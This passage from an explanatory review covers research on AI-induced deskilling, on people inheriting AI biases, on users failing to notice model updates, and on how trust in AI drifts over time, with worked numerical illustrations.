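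Scores at the start of a session are the better guide to ability, because participants hadn't talked to the chatbot for two weeks. Those scores showed no sign of improvement in spotting false news, but they aren't enough to establish that participants had become worse at it. The steeper fall straight after the conversations may have been due to tiredness or a habit of waiting for the chatbot's verdict.

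The main objection, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the study had no control group judging news for four weeks without the chatbot, so boredom or harder items could explain the decline. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* reports that accuracy after the conversations fell almost entirely on fabricated items and stayed stable on real ones. This pattern makes general carelessness a less likely explanation, but the fabricated items may still have been harder in the later sessions.

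Experienced professionals have more skill to lose than people who are still learning. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 doctors performed without AI, some before and some after their clinics began using AI that highlights possible growths. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the share of these examinations in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

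The researchers tested the doctors without AI both times, so the missing tool can't explain the fall in the detection rate. But they had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so a change in patients or workload could have caused it.

A Norwegian trial found no significant loss of ability after AI was taken away. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. They measured the share of examinations in which doctors found a polyp, or growth, of at least 5 millimetres. Among inexperienced doctors, this rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal. Among experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after. Neither group's rate after removal differed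 significantly from its starting rate.

The two studies may both be right. Budzyń and colleagues measured unaided examinations while the doctors were still using AI for other examinations. Pedersen and colleagues measured them after the AI was removed, and suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors work alone again. If so, a hospital with AI in only some rooms could see worse results in the others, even though its doctors would recover if they stopped using AI altogether.

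The Norwegian result also doesn't rule out a loss of skill. For experienced doctors, the 95% interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one Budzyń and colleagues found. These doctors gained nothing measurable from the AI, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The inexperienced doctors gained about 17 months of experience between the first phase and the last, which could have hidden a loss. Pedersen and colleagues also had no group that worked without AI throughout.

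AI may even help beginners learn. In Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, doctors who had trained with AI later did better on their own than those who had trained conventionally. However, this study looked back at the records of only six endoscopists, too few to separate the effect of the AI from differences between the doctors.

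### Learning the AI's mistakes

People can also learn errors from an AI and keep making them after it is taken away. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe an experiment by Vicente and colleagues (2025) in which medical trainees classified cases with an AI that was usually right but consistently wrong on one type of case. When the trainees later worked alone, they made errors on that type 26% of the time, compared with 1% for trainees who had never had the AI. On new, evenly balanced cases, those who had used the AI chose the answer that fitted its bias 76% of the time, compared with 39% for those who had not.

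On all other cases, the trainees who had used the AI did slightly better than the rest (almost no errors, compared with about 2%). Averaging over every case would therefore have hidden part of the problem. Tests of unaided ability need to include the cases where the AI tends to fail, and researchers should report those results separately.

The trainees may have behaved sensibly, since an adviser that is nearly always right is a reasonable guide to where to draw the line in a close case. But *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) reports an earlier experiment in which participants still copied the AI's bias after it was taken away, even though they had clear criteria, could do the task well without help, and could have noticed the AI's errors. The effect may also depend on the AI always erring in the same direction, which would make its mistakes easy to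 learn. Real systems can also have consistent biases, but people may be less likely to pick up the errors of a chatbot whose mistakes vary from one question to the next.

Training might reduce this problem with little effort. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), people who were warned that the AI could be wrong took on less of its bias. The warning presumably led them to check the AI's verdicts against the criteria they already knew. It would be less useful to someone who didn't know the criteria.

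The evidence on whether feedback on each case is a stronger remedy is ambiguous. Cabitza and Vicente (2026) gave some participants AI advice alone and others feedback after every case. Some of the later unaided cases depended on a diagnostic sign that participants had to discover for themselves. In the reanalysis by Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, the feedback group got 55.8% of these right, against 48.0% for the advice-only group. But the correct answer was positive in all of these cases, so participants who had only become more likely to answer "positive" would also have scored higher. The feedback group did worse on cases with known signs (74.2% against 78.3%), and the two groups' overall accuracy was almost the same.

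### What training could protect

Teachers of AI use often advise people to ask for explanations instead of answers. In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, 61% of the people with the chatbot said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems without it. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group.

These people chose how to use the chatbot, so their later results may have more to do with who they are than with the value of hints. Someone who wants to finish quickly will probably ask for answers and also skip hard problems later. Liu and colleagues point out that the groups had done about equally well on the pretest. But almost nobody skipped a pretest problem, so the pretest could not have shown who would later give up.

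The hint-giving chatbot in the Turkish school is better evidence, because the researchers decided which classes would get it. Pupils who used it had exam scores close to those of pupils without AI. However, it protected them by withholding answers, whereas training has to persuade people not to ask for answers they could get at once. Knowing how to ask for hints instead may not be enough, since the Toronto students with the most practice in making a chatbot act as a tutor did not report using AI for learning any more often than the others.

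In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tried to influence how much help people requested from a chatbot. In their experiment, 704 people practised fractions, most of them with a chatbot that gave only general guidance unless they explicitly asked for more. Between problems, some participants saw a summary of how much help they had requested and what this meant for their learning, with a prompt to reflect on their understanding. Others earned 10 points for a correct answer with no help or only general guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer.

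The summary roughly halved the odds of requesting a complete answer (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of success on a later test without the chatbot by about half (1.51). The latter would raise a 60% chance of solving a problem to about 69%. The points had no detectable effect on either outcome. People may ask for answers partly because they don't realise how much practice they are giving up, and a course could address that by having learners review their own chat histories. But Maier and colleagues gave their reminder between problems, just before people chose again, and a lesson given months earlier might have less influence.

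Advice to try a problem first is similarly appealing but has less direct evidence behind it. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave people logic puzzles before, during and after access to an AI, and varied the cost of asking it for help. People asked for help more often when it cost less. Those who put more independent effort into the puzzles while the AI was available improved more. But the researchers didn't control effort, so it may not have caused the improvement. People who enjoy puzzles may both try harder and learn faster.

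*Who Benefits from AI?* (Riedl and Bogert, 2024) studied feedback after an attempt on a much larger scale, using 403,010 chess games that about 52,000 people played against computer opponents on Lichess. Players make their moves alone and can then ask an AI to review the finished game. Each loss that a player had reviewed was associated with slightly more accurate moves later (0.05 points on a 100-point scale), and each reviewed win with slightly less accurate ones. This might suggest that people should study their failures, but players asked for a review after only 11% of losses, compared with 21% of wins.

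Once Riedl and Bogert corrected for the fact that keener players seek more feedback, both effects disappeared. The correction relies on differences in access to the reviews, such as whether a player had already discovered the feature. A player might discover it just when she starts to take chess seriously, which would make the correction unreliable. Riedl and Bogert reduce this risk by adjusting for how long and how much each person had played. Their result averages over the ways people chose to use the reviews, so it doesn't rule out a benefit for players who study them closely, which the data could not measure. It suggests that making an attempt before seeing the AI's answer does not guarantee learning.

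The Hechinger Report describes waiting briefly before using AI, to think and draft first, as promising but in need of more tests. None of these studies taught people to make this a habit and then tested them without AI weeks later. Trying first also takes time, so an employer might reserve it for skills that staff need to catch the AI's errors. The accountant's firm could ask her to do one tax calculation in ten by hand before she looks at the AI's version. This would keep her in practice and give the firm a regular record of how accurate she is without AI.

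## Whether users notice that the model has changed

People who retain their skills and remember all their training can still misjudge when to rely on an AI because they haven't updated their expectations since it changed. An employee who learned in January that a chatbot makes mistakes in sums may still be redoing its sums in December, when it gets nearly all of them right. She may also accept its references because the January model got them right, although the December model doesn't.

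### Expectations for each kind of task

Perceived capability is how often a user expects the AI to be right on a given kind of task. Researchers can compare it with measured capability, which is how often the AI turns out to be right when someone checks:

gap = share the user expects to be right − share that is right

A positive gap means the user overestimates the AI and may over-rely on it. A negative gap means she underestimates it and may do work herself that the AI would have done well.

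In the invented example below, a user gives an AI equal amounts of three kinds of work. Her expectations matched the old model exactly, and they stay the same when the developer replaces that model.

| Kind of task | Old model right | New model right | User expects | Gap with the new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Calculations | 60% | 85% | 60% | −25 |
| References | 75% | 50% | 75% | +25 |
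| All three | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 |

If a researcher asked her how often the AI is right overall, she would correctly answer 75%. But she now underestimates the accuracy of its calculations and overestimates the accuracy of its references, and the two errors cancel out in the average. Researchers can detect such errors by reporting the gap between estimated and actual accuracy for each kind of task, or by averaging the absolute gaps, which gives 16.7 points here.

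Perception lag is the time a user's expectations take to catch up with a change in the model. To measure it, researchers have to decide how close her expectations must be to the model's actual accuracy. If they allow a gap of 5 percentage points, and she takes ten weeks to reach an expectation within that gap, such as 80% of calculations being correct, her lag for calculations is ten weeks.

Users will probably take longer to notice that a model has improved than that it has gotten worse. Someone who trusts the AI's references will keep using them and may eventually run into a false one. But someone who does all her calculations herself may never find out that the AI can now do them.

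### How researchers find out what people expect

The most direct method is to show people an item and ask how likely the AI is to get it right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked participants for the probability that each of 40 answers was correct. By asking about many items, researchers can calculate a gap for each kind of task, which they can't do with a general question about the AI's quality.

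Stated probabilities cost nothing to get wrong, so researchers can also have people bet on the AI. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, used a game that works like a series of bets. Players who accepted the AI's recommendation earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could also pay for a perfect answer, which left them with nothing gained or lost. If p is the chance that the AI is right, accepting breaks even when:

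0.04 × p = 0.16 × (1 − p), so p = 0.8

A player who accepts therefore probably believes that the AI is right more than 80% of the time on objects of that kind. This inference is less reliable for players who dislike risk, because they may want better odds before accepting.

People also reveal their expectations in what they ask for. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examines the abilities that programmers assume a chatbot has when they write prompts. Someone who asks a chatbot to run a program, for example, presumably believes that it can. This method needs no questionnaire, so researchers could apply it to months of records. However, they can't use it to detect that someone underestimates an AI, because people rarely ask for what they think it can't do.

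Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, adapted item response theory, a method that exam designers use to separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In their experiment, 203 people answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, they estimated how many questions they had got right and how many an AI or another person had got right. The model is:

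expected score = f(perceived ability − perceived difficulty)

Here f converts the difference into a score from 0 to 12, with some random variation. If a user expects the AI to get 9 questions right in March and 7 in September, she may think less of the AI or may find the September questions harder. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by combining many people's estimates for many sets. They can also give the AI a separate perceived ability for each topic. This version predicted people's estimates better than one with a single ability, so people formed separate opinions of the AI's skill in each topic.

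Those opinions were still too uniform across topics. Participants expected an AI that was good at one topic to be good at the others. They expected this much more of an AI than of a person, although the real scores of the AI systems and the people varied across topics in similar ways. Participants assigned a weak AI lowered their estimates on all four topics after the first round, including maths and video games, where they had initially underestimated it. People who learn that a new model has failed at one task may likewise expect less of it at tasks where it has improved.

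Two-thirds of the participants saw the real scores after every set. Their estimates changed quickly over the first four to six sets and then slowly, but never became fully accurate. By the end, they still rated an accurate AI about 0.6 points out of 12 above an equally accurate person. If 16 rounds of immediate feedback on an unchanging AI don't fully correct people's expectations, ordinary use of a changing one probably won't either. But the participants were online workers judging language models much weaker than today's.

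### Judging an AI by what it has just done

Nobody can test an AI on everything, so users generalise from the answers they have seen. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected 18,972 examples of how people do this, using questions from 79 kinds of task. Participants first estimated how likely an unnamed LLM was to answer a question correctly. They then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate.

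For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their minds. In a statistical model fitted to the data, the average chance that they would was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. A few wrong answers could therefore influence expectations more than the same number of right ones, which would make people slower to recognize that a model has improved.

Vafa and colleagues also show how a more capable model can lead to worse results. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while a second can also do advanced calculus but fails at basic calculus. A user who sees the second model solve an advanced problem may trust it with all her maths, including the basic calculus it gets wrong, whereas she would have used the first model only for arithmetic.

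To test this on real models, they compared the statistical model's predictions of people's beliefs with the actual answers of eight LLMs. When right and wrong answers counted equally, the predicted beliefs matched GPT-4's answers best. When mistakes were very costly, they matched GPT-4's answers worst, because people would have been too confident in it on questions it got wrong. But the scores in that condition ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 on a 0-to-1 scale and came from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so they are weak evidence that larger models mislead people more. All eight models are also now old.

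The way an AI writes affects expectations too. Steyvers and colleagues measured how often people rated their confidence higher for a right answer than for a wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. People who read the LLMs' usual explanations scored 59% to 60%, while the probabilities that the LLMs assigned to their own answers scored 75% to 78%. These probabilities thus contained information about likely errors that the explanations did not convey.

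Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong. A developer could therefore raise users' opinion of a model just by releasing a version that writes more. Users did, however, respond sensibly to phrases such as "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the wording matched the LLM's internal confidence, people's judgements were more accurate. An update that changes how readily a model expresses doubt could make those phrases more or less reliable, even if its answers stay the same.

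### How an upgrade can lower a user's score

Bansal and colleagues borrowed the idea of backward compatibility from software engineering, where a new version of a program is backward compatible if it still works with everything built for the old one. They apply it to what users have learned about an AI:

compatibility = cases that both models get right / cases that the old model gets right

A score of 1 means that the new model makes no new errors. In one example, a doctor uses an AI that is 95% accurate at predicting which patients will return to hospital, and she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a model that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor has no reason to start checking those predictions, so she may make more mistakes than before.

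In an invented example, an old model is right on 80 of 100 cases. The user knows which 80, accepts the AI's answers there, and does the other 20 herself with 70% accuracy, so she gets 80 + 14 = 94 cases right. A new model is right on 90 cases but fails on 6 of the old 80, so its compatibility with the old model is 74/80, or 92.5%. If the user keeps her old rule, she gets 74 + 14 = 88 right, six fewer than before the upgrade and two fewer than if she had accepted all of the new model's answers.

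The last column shows another model that is also right on 90 cases but makes no new errors.

| What the user does | Old model | New model with 6 new errors | New model with no new errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| Keeps the old rule | 94 | 88 | 94 |
| Knows where the current model is right | 94 | 97 | 97 |

With the fully compatible model, a user who keeps her old rule does as well as before because compatibility protects her from new errors. She doesn't benefit from the model's new abilities, though, because compatibility alone doesn't make her aware of them.

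With the 6 new errors, she gets 88 cases right using her outdated rule, 9 fewer than the 97 she would get right if she knew the new model perfectly. If she is 70% accurate on every case, over-reliance accounts for 4.2 of these 9, because she would have got that many of the 6 newly wrong cases right herself. Under-reliance accounts for the other 4.8, because the new model is right on 16 of the 20 cases she still does alone, and she gets only 11.2 of those 16 right. Overall, she underestimates the model, expecting it to be right on 80 cases when it is right on 90, but she overestimates it on the cases where she relies on it.

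Bansal and colleagues observed such a loss in their game. Players decided whether objects were defective, with help from an AI that was wrong on objects with certain visible features, such as blue squares. They could learn which features from the result of each round. After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update raised the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85% for some players. Those whose update introduced no new errors did better than players whose AI never changed, while those whose update introduced new errors did worse, because they had to learn again when to trust the AI.

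New errors may be common when developers retrain a model. Bansal and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second versions performed better, but their compatibility with the first ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. Penalising new errors during training raised compatibility, at first with little loss of performance. These small classifiers are very different from a modern chatbot, so the figures don't show how compatible one chatbot is with the next.

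### Whether people detect an unannounced update

In the game, players learned the outcome of every round, but most users get much less feedback. *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025) tested whether people notice a change of model under more realistic conditions. The researchers recruited 252 people online to identify portraits from the American Civil War. In each of eight trials, participants looked for other photographs of the same person among results from a facial recognition model. The website chose at random between a model from 2017 and a more accurate one from 2021. From the second trial on, participants judged whether the model was the same as in the previous trial.

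Participants correctly judged whether the model had changed in 48.9% of 1,764 comparisons, about as often as if they had guessed. They recognised 57.0% of the changes but only 38.4% of the cases in which the model had stayed the same, which means they reported a change in 61.6% of those cases. They were inclined to answer "different" and showed no ability to detect an update, although Mohanty and colleagues describe them as better at identifying changes than at noticing continuity.

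The failure to notice the change is striking because the older model returned an average of 378 results and the newer one 20, and participants saw both result counts when they compared two trials. One explanation is that nearly every trial used a new portrait, so people could attribute any difference to the picture. Chatbot users face the same difficulty because they seldom ask exactly the same question twice.

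Participants did rate the newer model as more accurate than the older one (34 against 18 on a scale from −100 to 100). People can therefore think more highly of a better model without noticing that the model has changed. However, participants gave these ratings just after seeing each set of results, so the study doesn't show whether they expected more of the AI the next time.

Mohanty and colleagues conclude that the better model hardly improved people's performance. Participants found 63% of the correct matches with it, against 56% with the old one, and were no better at avoiding false matches. But these percentages count only correct matches that the model had included in its results, and the new model included more of them (76% of all correct matches, against 54%). Multiplying each model's two percentages suggests, very roughly, that people would find 48% of all correct matches with the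 new model and 30% with the old one. Users can benefit from an unnoticed improvement in a search task, because they look through the results anyway, but not in a task they no longer give to the AI.

A second study tested what happens when people know about the update. Ten regular users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying such portraits, spent two weeks switching between the two models and keeping a diary. They knew which model was new but not how it differed. They preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27, and both for 19. Their explanations of how the models differed often contradicted one another. One user thought the old model was slower because it returned more results, although both took the same time.

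### Unexplained changes

In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, Hatherley (2025) calls this problem "update opacity", which occurs when even experts can't tell why the current version of a model gives a different output for a case than an earlier version did. Suppose a doctor enters the same symptoms and history for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and receives different diagnoses. She can't assume that the later diagnosis is better, because an update can introduce errors. She also can't ask the AI what changed, as she could ask a colleague who had revised an opinion.

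Hatherley argues that this slows users' readjustment. After an update, people have to learn again when to rely on the AI, and they make avoidable mistakes in the meantime. If they don't understand how the model has changed, they have to discover its new weaknesses one error at a time. The argument is plausible, but Hatherley doesn't measure the delay. The evidence for a drop after updates comes from Bansal and colleagues, who did not compare explained updates with unexplained ones. An experiment could do this by describing the AI's new errors to only some players.

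Hatherley considers "update cards" that list changes in a model's performance and known weaknesses, but these describe the model in general and may not help with a particular patient. If the developer updates the model every few days, nobody may have time to write or read the cards. Ordinary explanations of an AI's output don't show users what has changed, because they describe only the current version.

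A system's behaviour can change even when the model does not. *Silent Updates* (2026) defines a silent update as an undisclosed change that materially affects how an AI system behaves for its users. Examples include changes to safety filters or to the rules that decide which model handles a request, and the replacement of one model by another mid-session. *Update Opacity* (2026) extends Hatherley's argument to such changes and warns that users' understanding can remain based on an earlier state of the system. An unchanged version number therefore does not guarantee that the system still works as it did when someone took a course.

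Large announced releases do attract attention. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) examines Reddit discussions of major chatbot releases from several companies. Users judged the releases by what the models could do, as well as by reliability, access, continuity and their attachment to the old model. Reactions varied widely between companies and releases. The study recommends that companies keep established models available during a transition where possible. This would also let users compare the old and new models' answers to the same question.

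*Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 122,000 Reddit conversations in creative communities from April 2022 to February 2025. Most discussion of AI literacy was about using the tools to get work done, while talk about AI's capabilities surged only around high-profile events. People may therefore revise their expectations after a famous release and pay little attention to smaller changes between releases. But neither study can measure perception lag, because people who post about an update have already noticed it, and neither compared users' opinions with the models' accuracy.

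### Developers who misjudged their own speed

People can also be wrong about how much an AI helps them, even after weeks of use. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 16 experienced developers to list 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, then decided at random whether the developer could use AI for each task.

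Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning also wrongly predicted savings, of 39% and 38% respectively.

The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times, both with AI (0.64) and without it (0.59), so they were not simply bad at estimating time. But each developer did each task only once and so never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have wrongly assumed that it was also faster.

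All the developers had received basic live training, in which the researchers checked that they could prompt an AI code editor, accept its changes and undo them. The training taught them to operate the tool but did not correct their beliefs about its benefits. The study measured how much time they believed the tool saved, which is different from how capable they believed it was. A developer could know exactly how often the AI's code was right and still underestimate the time spent checking and repairing it.

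*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up that began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the original developers now took 18% less time with AI (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR (2026) believes the true saving was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. The researchers had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off others.

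Developers in the follow-up seem to have had some idea of where AI would help most, even though the first group had been wrong about whether it helped at all. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the data, estimates that AI saved 12% of the time on tasks where developers had expected a large saving, compared with 6% overall.

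Together, the studies suggest that users can expect too much of a model as well as too little. The developers who believed in early 2025 that AI saved them a fifth of their time were wrong, but the same belief may have been about right a year later. A manager who told experienced programmers to avoid AI because of the first study could have been giving bad advice within months.

### Lessons that outlast a version

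A course that teaches the weaknesses of last year's model can leave people worse off than no course. If it convinces an accountant that chatbots can't add, she will stop giving them sums and won't see them improve. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) cites research showing that people tend to decide that an LLM either can or can't do something. This may make the lesson especially hard to correct, because someone who has learned that an LLM can't do a task has little reason to try again.

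The opposite lesson, that models keep getting better and need less checking, is also risky. A user who sees more right answers overall will probably become less watchful everywhere, and so may miss new errors. In the illustration with 100 cases, the new model makes half as many errors as the old one, but 6 of its 10 errors are on cases the user had learned she didn't need to check.

Training could prevent both mistakes by teaching people to retest the model. Users would keep a small set of real tasks with known answers and give them to the AI after each announced update, and every month or so in case of unannounced ones. The set needs tasks the AI used to fail as well as tasks it used to get right.

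The two halves of the test require different amounts of work. In the illustration, the new model solves 80% of the cases that the old one failed. Five attempts would be expected to produce four right answers, so the user would quickly see the improvement. New errors are harder to find because they affect only 7.5% of the cases she trusts. The chance of seeing at least one in n tests is:

1 − 0.925ⁿ

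Ten tests would reveal an error 54% of the time, and she would need 39 for a 95% chance. Few employees would do this for every kind of task, but an employer could run the tests once and tell everyone the results. *You've Changed* (2025) presents a way for software to detect changes in an LLM from its outputs, without relying on the provider to announce them. The method can't identify the cause of a change in an application's behaviour, so people would still have to find out which tasks were affected.

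Users can catch some errors without knowing a particular model's weaknesses, for example by opening a cited source, adding up a column again or running a piece of code. A course could teach these checks as lasting skills and present current weaknesses as examples, labelled with the model's name and the month of the test. It could also warn people against judging a new model by one impressive answer or by the length of its explanations.

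Learners could practise by predicting how well a model will do on several kinds of task, testing it, and then repeating the exercise with a different model. Pupils in the French workshop predicted whether a prompt would work before they tried it, but they used only one chatbot. Using two would let learners see for themselves that their expectations of one model may be wrong for the next. None of the studies here tested such a lesson, and the results of Kelly and colleagues suggest that seeing scores may not be enough to correct people's expectations. A trainer might need to point out, for each task, whether the prediction was too high or too low.

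## How trust changes over weeks and months

Trust drift is a change in trust over time that changes in the model's performance do not explain. For example, a user may learn in January how accurate a model is and trust it far more by June, although the model is the same and she has not tested it again. Trust drift can undo the benefit of a good course, because someone may remember every lesson and still check the model's output less and less as the months pass.

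### What counts as trust drift

An employee might rate her trust in a chatbot at 5 out of 7 in January and 4 in June. The table gives four possible reasons for the drop.

| What happened | What the lower rating reflects |
|---|---|
| The chatbot began making more mistakes in her work, and she noticed | Justified updating |
| She answered the June survey an hour after finding a false reference | Noise |
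| She now takes "trust" to mean using an answer without checking it, a stricter standard than in January | A different reading of the question |
| She heard colleagues complain about AI, although it works as well for her as before | Trust drift |

Justified updating is a change in trust that the evidence about an AI supports. It usually follows a change in the model, but it can also happen when the model stays the same. For example, a new user who expects 60% of answers to be right should trust the AI more after finding that 90% are. This is still drift by the definition above, so drift is not always a mistake. To judge whether it is sensible, researchers need to know what evidence the person saw. In an experiment by Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), 240 people used a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The researchers fixed the AI's accuracy on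 each task, so they could compare people's changes in belief with those of an ideal learner who follows the rules of probability (a Bayesian benchmark).

Noise is easier to estimate. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *Authorship Drift*, had 302 people write an essay with the help of GPT-4.1 and rate their trust in it from 1 to 7 after every exchange. They then calculated how far one person's rating must move before random error becomes an unlikely explanation:

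minimal detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × standard error of measurement

The standard error of measurement is the typical random error in a single rating, and √2 appears because a change involves two ratings. The result was 2.04 points, which implies a typical error of about 0.7. The employee's one-point fall is therefore weak evidence that her trust fell. A group's average is much more precise because random errors mostly cancel out. In a group of 300 with errors of this size, random error alone would rarely move the average by more than 0.12 points.

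Changes in how people interpret a trust question don't cancel out if a whole group shifts its standard in the same direction. Training alone could cause such a shift. After a course on AI errors, people may require more of an AI before they say they trust it, and so give lower ratings without expecting more mistakes than before. Researchers can check for this by having participants rate the same description each time, such as an AI that gets 80 out of 100 references right. If the rating of that description falls from 5 to 4, people are using the scale differently.

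The usual check on a questionnaire is its internal consistency, or how well the answers agree with one another, and it can't detect this. The Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM), a German research institute, surveyed the same group of Americans six times about their attitudes to AI and found that the questionnaire's internal consistency rose from 0.92 to 0.95, where 1 is the maximum. Respondents may have formed firmer opinions or started answering with less thought, or those who answered less consistently may have dropped out.

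### Questionnaires, behaviour and logs

Researchers have measured trust by surveying people, observing whether they use a system, and recording their eye movements and the skin's electrical response. *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making* cites earlier research that found little agreement among these measures. Some disagreement is to be expected because surveys measure beliefs, while the other methods record behaviour or bodily reactions.

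Conclusions about how trust changes can also depend on which questionnaire a researcher uses. In *From "usefulness" to "dependence"*, Zhang (2026) surveyed 524 Chinese university students four times over 18 months. Their average trust in LLMs went from 4.38 out of 7 to 3.96, 3.92 and finally 4.49, while their concerns about the technology fell steadily from 6.08 to 4.02. Trust and concern both fell in the first six months, although one would expect trust to rise as concerns eased, since both scales include a statement about whether LLMs produce accurate or reliable content. Other statements in the two scales, on matters such as privacy and official certification, may explain the difference.

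Zhang's figures also need confirmation from another study, because all 524 students completed all four surveys, and it is very unusual for nobody to drop out in 18 months. Almost all the students were in the humanities and social sciences. Free Chinese models such as DeepSeek were also spreading at the time, so students may have been rating different systems by the end.

Behavioural measures do not depend on how people interpret words. Researchers can give people right and wrong AI answers at each test and record which they accept. However, people who are busy or less sure of themselves may accept more answers even if their trust in the AI has not increased.

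Unlike repeated ratings, logs of everyday use don't interrupt people, and they cover the months between tests. In the study by Park and colleagues, 19.2% of participants said the repeated ratings had distracted them or made them more mindful of their choices. But a log doesn't show why someone accepted an answer.

Drexel University's *What Do People Really Think About Generative AI?* describes a study of more than 230,000 Reddit posts from November 2022 to June 2025, of which 31% expressed trust and 26% distrust. The share expressing trust rose modestly around several major product releases in 2023. Different people post each month, though, so the share can change even if no individual's trust does.

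Combining these measures matters most when use has become a habit. In an invented example, an analyst opens a chatbot each morning out of habit. She rates her trust in it at 6 in January and 4 in June. In both months she has it draft 30 emails a week and sends 85% of the drafts unchanged. Her ratings suggest that she has become more cautious, but she is as exposed to the chatbot's errors as before.

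Zhang's survey measures habit separately from frequency of use, with statements such as "I use AI without thinking". If the analyst strongly agrees, habit is more likely to explain her use of the chatbot, but her employer may also require it, or she may not have time to write the emails herself. Her firm could test for habit by asking her to decide before each email, for a week, whether to use the chatbot or write it herself. If she then uses the chatbot much less, habit had probably been hiding her loss of trust.

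In *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, Kahr (2025) found across several experiments and a field study that trust and reliance were related but changed differently over time.

### A simple updating rule

A simple rule can illustrate how trust might drift without any change in the model. Let T be a person's trust, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Each apparent success moves trust a fraction a of the way to 1, and each noticed failure moves it a fraction b of the way to 0:

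after a success: new trust = T + a × (1 − T)

after a noticed failure: new trust = T − b × T

Let s be the share of answers that look like successes and f the share that the person notices are failures. The average rise per answer is s × a × (1 − T), and the average fall is f × b × T. Trust stops changing, on average, when the two are equal:

settling level = s × a / (s × a + f × b)

Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and the user notices every error. Suppose also that a is 0.05 and b is 0.15, so a failure counts three times as much as a success. Trust then settles at 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.015) = 0.75. These values are illustrative and don't come from an experiment.

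Suppose two errors in three go unnoticed. The user takes them for successes, so s rises to 0.967 and f falls to 0.033. Trust settles near 0.91, even though the model has not improved. If a user gradually stopped checking, her trust would drift from 0.75 towards 0.91, and she might think she had learned from experience.

If T is the share of answers the user expects to be right, a T of 0.91 almost exactly matches the AI's 90% accuracy, so she would appear well calibrated in a survey. But she catches only a third of the AI's errors and overreacts to the ones she catches, and these two mistakes happen to cancel out.

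Under this rule, survey results can also depend heavily on timing. When the user notices every error, the average distance between her trust and its settling level shrinks by 6% with each answer, so it halves in about 11 answers. Someone who asks ten questions a day gets halfway in little more than a day, while someone who asks two a week needs over five weeks. After one month, a survey would find that the first person's trust had settled while the second person's was still changing. A single noticed failure would lower trust from 0.75 to 0.64, and recovering the loss would take eight successes in a row.

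### How published models differ

In 1992, Lee and Moray proposed an early mathematical model of trust in machines, based on people operating a simulated pasteurisation plant. The model predicted trust from the previous level of trust, the plant's performance and whether faults occurred. As in the simple rule, past trust carries over, so the effect of a fault fades gradually. Unlike the simple rule, the model has weights estimated from participants' ratings.

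*Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* applies computational modelling to a task in which people identified deepfakes (AI-made fake media) with advice from an AI. Expectations also matter in the simple rule, where a success raises trust more when trust is low because the success is more surprising.

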